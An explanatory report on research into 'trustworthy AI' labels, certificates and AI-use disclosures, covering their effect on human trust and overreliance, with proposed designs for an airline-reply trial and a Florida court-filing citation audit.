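*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional systems. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to screen applicants. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" mark rated their trust in the system's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer mark that named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which raised trust about half a point more than the short mark did. A list of requirements doesn't show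 how well MyJob met them, so at least some of the extra trust came from the mark looking more thorough.

In the third experiment, with 846 people, mostly in Britain, the mark also raised trust in a music recommender, and the mark's effect did not differ significantly with the stakes. People who had seen a certified system trusted uncertified systems less. This could lead people to rely too little on a good system that lacks a mark only because its maker never applied for one.

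These experiments can't show whether people trusted the systems too much, because the systems didn't exist and their accuracy couldn't be measured. Participants in the third experiment read that a panel of experts had verified the certified system, so it was reasonable for them to trust it more.

Other studies have found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals on AI systems generally didn't change trust, although trust rose among people who trusted the organization that issued the seal. One possible reason for the mixed results, discussed in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), is that a mark may make the most difference when a system seems moderately trustworthy, and less when people already trust or reject it. The 16 people interviewed for that paper, who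 work with AI or study it, disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify their own systems, and their trust in a label depended heavily on who backed it. One compared a sample label to the ones on washing machines and called it consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

#### The robo-advisor with a mathematical proof

Formal verification gives much stronger assurance than an ordinary certificate. Engineers express a property of an AI system as a logical formula, then use software to prove that the property holds for every possible input, while testing can show this only for the inputs tested. For a robo-advisor (an automated financial adviser), they might prove that the system never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk.

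Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether a mathematical proof that a robo-advisor works correctly affects trust and investment. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser. One group read about a robo-advisor with no assurance. A second read that TÜV, an organization best known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified it. A third read that it had the mathematical proof, and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

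| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested | Median amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust in the robo-advisor or the amount invested. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median investment for the verified system, but many people chose round numbers such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median could have shifted a lot if a few people had chosen differently. The average investment was about €4,300 higher with the verified system than with no assurance. Because investments varied so widely, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000.

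The proof raised people's average rating of how well they understood the system from 2.95 to 3.30 out of 5, although the study materials didn't explain formal verification in much depth.

Participants responded far more strongly to the adviser's returns than to a proof that it respects clients' preferences. Half read that the adviser had gained 10% a year on their imaginary money over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. The first group rated its dependability at 4.91 on a seven-point scale and the second at 3.42, even though the text said that market conditions were partly responsible. The proof is better evidence of how the adviser works than one run of returns.

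These participants seem to have trusted the proof too little. However, they had no real money at stake, and the text told them what each kind of assurance did not cover. The certificate, for example, came with a warning that it did not ensure the robo-advisor worked correctly. Real companies have little reason to put such a warning next to a certification mark.

People may assume that a seal or certificate covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of a seal that covered only online shops' business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal also expected better products. A certificate for an AI system's fairness or data protection could likewise lead people to overestimate the system's accuracy.

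#### What happens once people use the system?

In an online experiment, people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Certification raised their trust and made them less vigilant before they used the system, according to *Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of the experiment. After they had used it, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been. Certification also seems to have made their reliance more appropriate by helping them accept correct advice from an unreliable system.

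Lower vigilance therefore doesn't always lead to worse decisions. But people in the experiment could learn how reliable the system was, whereas a judge who doesn't look up a certified citation may never find out that it was invented.

### How good does the check have to be?

Whether people trust a "checked" mark too much depends on how many errors the check behind it catches and how much less people check for themselves when they see it. Suppose readers normally check half of all items but only 10% of marked ones, and that they choose items at random and catch every error in the items they check.

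Without the mark, 50 of every 100 errors slip through. With it, the check first removes a share *q* of the errors, and readers then miss 90% of the rest. Fewer errors slip through if:

*0.9 × (1 − q) < 0.5*

*1 − q < 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.556*

*q > 0.444*

The check must therefore catch more than 44% of errors for the mark to help. If it catches 60%, 36 of the 100 errors get past both the check and the readers. If it catches 20%, 72 get past both, and readers would be better off without the mark.

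If readers check a share *a* of items without the mark and *b* with it, the check behind the mark must catch more than (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) of the errors for fewer errors to get through.

| Items readers check without the mark | Items readers check with the mark | Errors the check must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | over 17% |
| 50% | 10% | over 44% |
| 50% | 0% | over 50% |
| 90% | 10% | over 89% |
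| 10% | 2% | over 8% |

The same mark can therefore help careless readers but harm careful ones. Almost any check helps a reader who rarely looked, but one who used to check 90% of items needs an excellent check to replace that work. If readers' own checks catch only 80% of the errors they examine, the threshold in the main example falls from 44% to about 35%, because those checks were catching fewer errors.

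These thresholds are based only on errors and leave out the time that readers save. In the earlier example, eight of 100 documents were wrong, a check took 1 unit of effort, and catching an error saved 15 units. Readers who check 50 documents at random catch four errors on average and gain 4 × 15 − 50 = 10 units. If the mark cuts their checking to ten documents, they save 40 units and do better overall as long as somebody else's check catches more than about 7% of the errors. If each error does ten times as much harm, that threshold rises to about 41%. A fairly shallow check may therefore be good enough for product descriptions but not for court filings, where errors do more harm.

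#### Shallow and outdated checks

Readers can't tell from the word "checked" whether the check catches 90% of errors or 10%.

A check can also be thorough but narrow. Suppose "verified" on a brief means only that somebody confirmed that each cited case exists, and this catches every invented case. If 60 of every 100 errors are invented cases and the other 40 are misdescriptions of real ones, the check catches 60% of errors, well above the 44% threshold. If only 30 are invented cases, the check falls below the threshold, and a judge who goes from checking half the citations to checking 10% will let 63 errors through instead of 50.

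Checks can also get worse over time. Dang and Nguyen warn that a university could produce AI materials faster than it adds time for checking them, or that an update could change the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, while the label stays the same. Suppose a tutor's check catches 60% of errors, and the amount of material then triples. With no extra time, the tutor can check only a third of it and will catch about 20% of the errors. Students who had good reason to relax in the first year would now trust the label too much, with no way of knowing that the check had become less effective.

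Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. They also suggest logging how long each check took and what it changed, so that course teams can notice a decline in checking before it affects students. A mark could include some of this information. Students who read "Dr. Lee compared the definitions with the lecture slides on 3 October" would know that the quiz answers might not have been checked, and that any material added in November still needed checking.

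## What studies would settle the question?

Governments seldom know whether a disclosure works before they require it. In *How Effective Are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, Fraas and Lutter (2016) examined major US regulations issued from 2008 to 2013 and four federal agencies' reviews of their existing rules. They found that agencies rarely based a disclosure mandate on a controlled study of whether it helped people understand the information.

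Understanding a disclosure may not be enough to improve people's decisions. An article summarized on Public Citizen's consumer law blog criticizes two large testing efforts, one for EU investment funds and one for American mortgage forms, for assuming that people who understand a disclosure will make better decisions. People would easily pass a comprehension test on an AI label, since anyone who notices the words "AI was used" will understand them.

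Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to change the list of systems that need transparency measures under Article 50, but it doesn't require anyone to run an experiment. The Digital Services Act is more useful to researchers. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms to assess their measures against serious risks, and those measures include deepfake labels. Researchers could ask how often people shared similar videos with and without a label. But platforms don't attach labels at random, so a difference in sharing might have other causes, and researchers can't use Article 40 to request data from courts or small publishers.

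Two studies could settle much more of the question. A randomized trial would show how disclosures affect the people who read them, and an audit of court filings would show whether AI-use certificates change what lawyers file.

### A six-week trial with real money

Suppose researchers hire people to review draft replies to an airline's passengers. Each participant gets 20 replies a week, decides whether to send or reject each one, and can search the airline's full policy. The passengers' questions come from closed cases, so no passenger receives a wrong answer.

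Participants start each week with a $40 bonus. They lose $4 for every wrong reply they send and $1 for every correct one they reject. The bonus doesn't depend on how long they take, so checking uses up their own time.

Everyone knows that AI wrote some of the replies. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of five groups, which see different things beside a reply:

- nothing
- "AI was used"
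- "AI was used, and a member of staff checked this reply"
- "AI was used", plus the AI's error rate on that kind of question
- a link to the relevant paragraph of the policy, with no mention of AI

| Replies each week | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI, about refunds | 6 | 3 |
| AI, about baggage | 6 | 1 |
| Human | 8 | 1 |

In the four disclosure groups, eight of the 12 AI replies, picked at random, carry the disclosure. The other four don't, as if their writers had broken the rule. Without them, the trial couldn't show whether disclosure on some AI replies makes people trust the undisclosed ones more.

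The AI in this trial should make more mistakes than people do, because otherwise the bare label could not help. It should also be worse on refunds than on baggage, so that participants can use a stated error rate to decide what to check. A few of the links should lead to the wrong paragraph, as real ones sometimes do.

The word "checked" has to be true, so a member of staff reads every AI reply beforehand and the researchers use only those that pass. Any wrong replies in the study therefore contain errors that the check missed. All five groups see the same replies, but only one learns about the check. Suppose that group sends 50% of the wrong replies and the group with no disclosure sends 40%. The certificate would still reduce errors if the check had caught more than a fifth of all wrong replies, because catching exactly a fifth would bring the 50% down to 40% (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4).

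#### What to record

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend studies with planted errors that track whether people verify what they read. They point out that people who rely heavily on AI and rarely check its output may be overrelying even when the usual scores look fine. For example, someone who sends a correct AI-written reply without reading it is right only by luck.

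The trial should therefore keep four records:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Skepticism | Ask how likely the reply is to be wrong, for one reply in five |
| Verification | Log whether the person opened the policy and reached the right paragraph |
| Reliance | Record whether the person sent or rejected the reply |
| Losses | Add up the money lost and the minutes spent |

Asking about every reply would itself remind people to be skeptical, which is why the first question appears only occasionally.

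The losses show whether a change in reliance was worthwhile. If people with no disclosure send 40% of the five wrong replies, they lose $8 a week. A label that cut that share to 35% would save $1 a week, but rejecting one more correct reply a week would cancel the saving.

People in the disclosure groups will have seen 48 disclosures by the end of the study, whereas participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw the disclaimer four times. Comparing the first week with the sixth would show whether people stop noticing the disclosures.

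A quarter of the replies in the trial are wrong, probably far more than in most offices. People may look less carefully when errors are rare, so researchers should repeat the trial with perhaps one wrong reply in 20. They would need many more participants, because each person would see fewer errors.

#### How many people?

The standard formula for comparing two percentages is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

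*n* is the number of decisions about wrong replies in each group, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of wrong replies that people send without and with the disclosure. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding an effect if the disclosure does nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

Detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 35% would take about 1,470 decisions per group (7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025). Detecting a fall from 40% to 38%, which is closer to what some of the label experiments found, would take about 9,330 per group.

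These figures assume independent decisions, but a person who sends one wrong reply is more likely to send the next. If each person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between them is *ρ*, researchers must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Each person sees five wrong replies in the sixth week. To detect the five-point fall in that week alone, with a correlation of 0.2, researchers would need 1,470 × 1.8, or about 2,650 decisions, which takes 530 people per group.

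The trial also compares four disclosures with none, which gives it four chances of a false positive. Using a stricter significance level of 1.25% for each comparison raises the required sample to about 750 people per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, researchers need to recruit about 940 per group, or 4,700 in total. Their bonuses would cost roughly $800,000, which is a lot for a psychology experiment but little compared with the cost of a rule that applies to a whole continent.

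### Florida's change of rules

The trial can't show whether lawyers check more when they have to sign a certificate. A study of Florida's courts might, because several of them adopted AI rules in early 2026 and the rules ended a few months later.

Miami-Dade's order took effect on 15 January (Benjamin, *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*), and Broward issued one the same month (Marbut, 2026, *Courts have their eyes on artificial intelligence*). In February, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026), which covers Brevard and Seminole counties, required lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose generative AI use on the face of a filing and add a certification. In May, Miami-Dade and Broward issued matching orders requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify that they had verified the AI's citations and factual claims (WLRN, 2026, *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order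 transparency on AI usage*).

On 28 May, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) barred such local requirements from 15 June, when the statewide rule took effect. Circuits with local orders therefore replaced one certificate with another, while the other circuits got a rule about citations for the first time.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of circuit over three periods. The table shows hypothetical numbers of bad filings per 10,000, where a bad filing is one that cites a case that doesn't exist.

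| | Before local orders | During local orders | After the statewide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits with local orders | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Other circuits | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Difference | +4 | −1 | +4 |

The second row suggests that fake citations were becoming more common everywhere, which would explain why the first row shows almost no change under the local orders and a large increase under the statewide rule. Compared with the other circuits, those with local orders went from four more bad filings per 10,000 to one fewer, so the orders seem to have prevented about five per 10,000. The return to four more after the orders ended supports that conclusion.

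The statewide rule took effect in every Florida circuit on the same day, so researchers would need to compare Florida with other states to measure how well it works. The local orders required both disclosure and certification, so either one could have produced the benefit. To separate their effects, researchers would need to study courts that require only one.

### Auditing every filing in the sample

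Charlotin's database comes from legal decisions, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody caught. Researchers would instead take a random sample of filings that cite at least one case and check every citation in them.

Researchers could test journals' rules on declaring AI use by using software to count fabricated references, then comparing journals that adopted the rules at different times. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, used such software to check 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Reviewers examined a sample of the results and found that 91% of the references the software called fabricated really were. The researchers didn't measure what share of all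 fabricated references the software found.

Legal citations are harder to check because many court opinions aren't in free databases. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI tools on excerpts from legal briefs and on descriptions of court rulings, many with known errors. The table compares GPT-5, running in a system built for the task, with Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
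|---|---|---|
| **Errors found, by type** | | |
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed ruling | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **Overall** | | |
| Errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |

The tools look good at finding invented cases, but the test was easy because its fake citations referred to series of law reports that don't exist. A chatbot usually invents a case in a real series, so researchers should plant realistic fakes among the Florida filings and measure how many their tool finds. Newer models may do better than these two.

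False alarms are a bigger problem. About 10% of the real citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, the free database the tools searched, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the missing ones in the test. Those errors alone amount to false alarms on about 2.5% of real citations. In a filing with 12 citations, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. If one filing in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 47,000 would contain 47 bad filings and more than 12,000 good ones that were wrongly flagged.

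A reviewer has to look up every flagged citation in a commercial database, without knowing which court the filing came from or when it was filed. Checking the roughly 14,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take about 470 hours. The reviewer also has to separate invented cases from typing errors, which the tools found even in briefs from before ChatGPT.

Even rare mistakes in this review would matter. If one good filing in 2,000 were still wrongly counted as bad, a true fall from 10 bad filings per 10,000 to five would look like a fall from 15 to 10.

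### What could mislead the comparison?

Courts often adopt rules after something goes wrong. By October 2025, the federal court district that includes Miami had seven recorded cases of AI fabrication, the most of any American jurisdiction, according to Cronkite News (2025). The local state courts issued their orders three months later. If a court acts after an unusually bad period, the number of fabrications may fall even if the order does nothing. Researchers should audit filings from at least a year before the orders and check that the two kinds of circuit had followed similar trends. The change in June is more useful than the changes in January and February because the state Supreme Court chose the date for everyone.

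Rising AI use could hide a real benefit of disclosure rules. The share of federal complaints that an AI detector flagged rose from 10.5% in 2025 to 18.0% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. If bad filings rose in proportion, a certificate requirement that prevented 40% of them would leave the total about the same as the year before. Comparing circuits with and without the requirement accounts for this only if AI use grew equally fast in both, so researchers should also run a detector on the sampled filings.

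The people who file are also changing, so researchers should analyze lawyers and people without lawyers separately. They should also sample filings by date submitted, including those from cases that ended quickly. *The New Pro Se* found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to be dismissed, and at an earlier stage, so a sample of long-running cases would miss many of them.

Lawyers who work in several courts could make certificates look less effective than they are. A Miami lawyer who starts checking citations because of the local order will probably check them in Tampa too, which would improve the filings in the comparison group. Researchers could use bar numbers to find lawyers who file in only one circuit and analyze them separately. Sampling at most one filing per lawyer would also prevent a single careless firm from dominating the results.

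It would also be safest to leave out filings from 28 May to 14 June. Lawyers knew from 28 May that the local orders would end, and the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded the circuit's order on 1 June, two weeks early.

Finally, researchers should compare circuits using all filings, whether or not they carried a certificate. Careful lawyers are probably more likely to comply, so comparing signers with non-signers would make the certificate look more effective than it is.

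### How many filings?

The size of the study depends largely on how common bad filings are, which nobody knows. The table shows how many filings researchers need to detect a halving of that rate, with the same power and significance level as before. The last column is for the Florida comparison, which needs more filings because chance affects four rates instead of two (before and during the local orders, in both kinds of circuit).

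| Bad filings without a certificate | Simple comparison, per group | Florida comparison, per circuit type and period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 10,900 |
| 1 in 300 | 14,100 | 32,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 110,000 |

If the audit finds only 80% of bad filings, the 47,000 rises to about 59,000. In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand court documents would find. An audit of that size could measure common errors, but if one filing in 1,000 is bad, it has a 37% chance of finding none.

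At that rate, the Florida comparison would need about 440,000 filings in total, and the affected circuits may not have received enough filings with case citations in five months. A small audit should therefore estimate the rate before anyone pays for the full study.

A randomized trial inside the courts would need far fewer filings. The state Supreme Court's order bars local certificates but lets courts warn people about sanctions for inaccurate filings. The electronic filing system could show a warning to a random half of filers when they upload a document. With 47,000 filings per group, that would test the warning without most of the problems above. Testing a certificate or a required link the same way would need the Supreme Court's permission.

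### Which results would favor which rule?

Researchers should publish their criteria before they see the data. These would be reasonable:

| Favors | Result of the airline trial | Result of the Florida audit |
|---|---|---|
| Bare labels | "AI was used" reduces total losses, counting labeled and unlabeled replies, and still does in week six | Filings that disclose AI use are bad much more often than those that don't |
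| Certificates | The check removes more errors than people's extra trust lets through | Bad filings fall in circuits with local orders relative to the others, and the difference disappears after June |
| Neither | Neither statement reduces losses, or links and error rates reduce them much more | The results rule out any fall big enough to justify the paperwork |

The Florida result for bare labels could be the opposite. If mainly careful lawyers disclose, filings with a disclosure will contain fewer fakes.

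A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't by itself count against a rule, since the study might simply have been too small.

Certificates could also improve filings and still leave courts worse off, if judges and opposing lawyers become too lax about checking them. Researchers could detect this by comparing the audit with the court record to see which fakes anyone had caught. With so few bad filings, though, they could detect only a large change.
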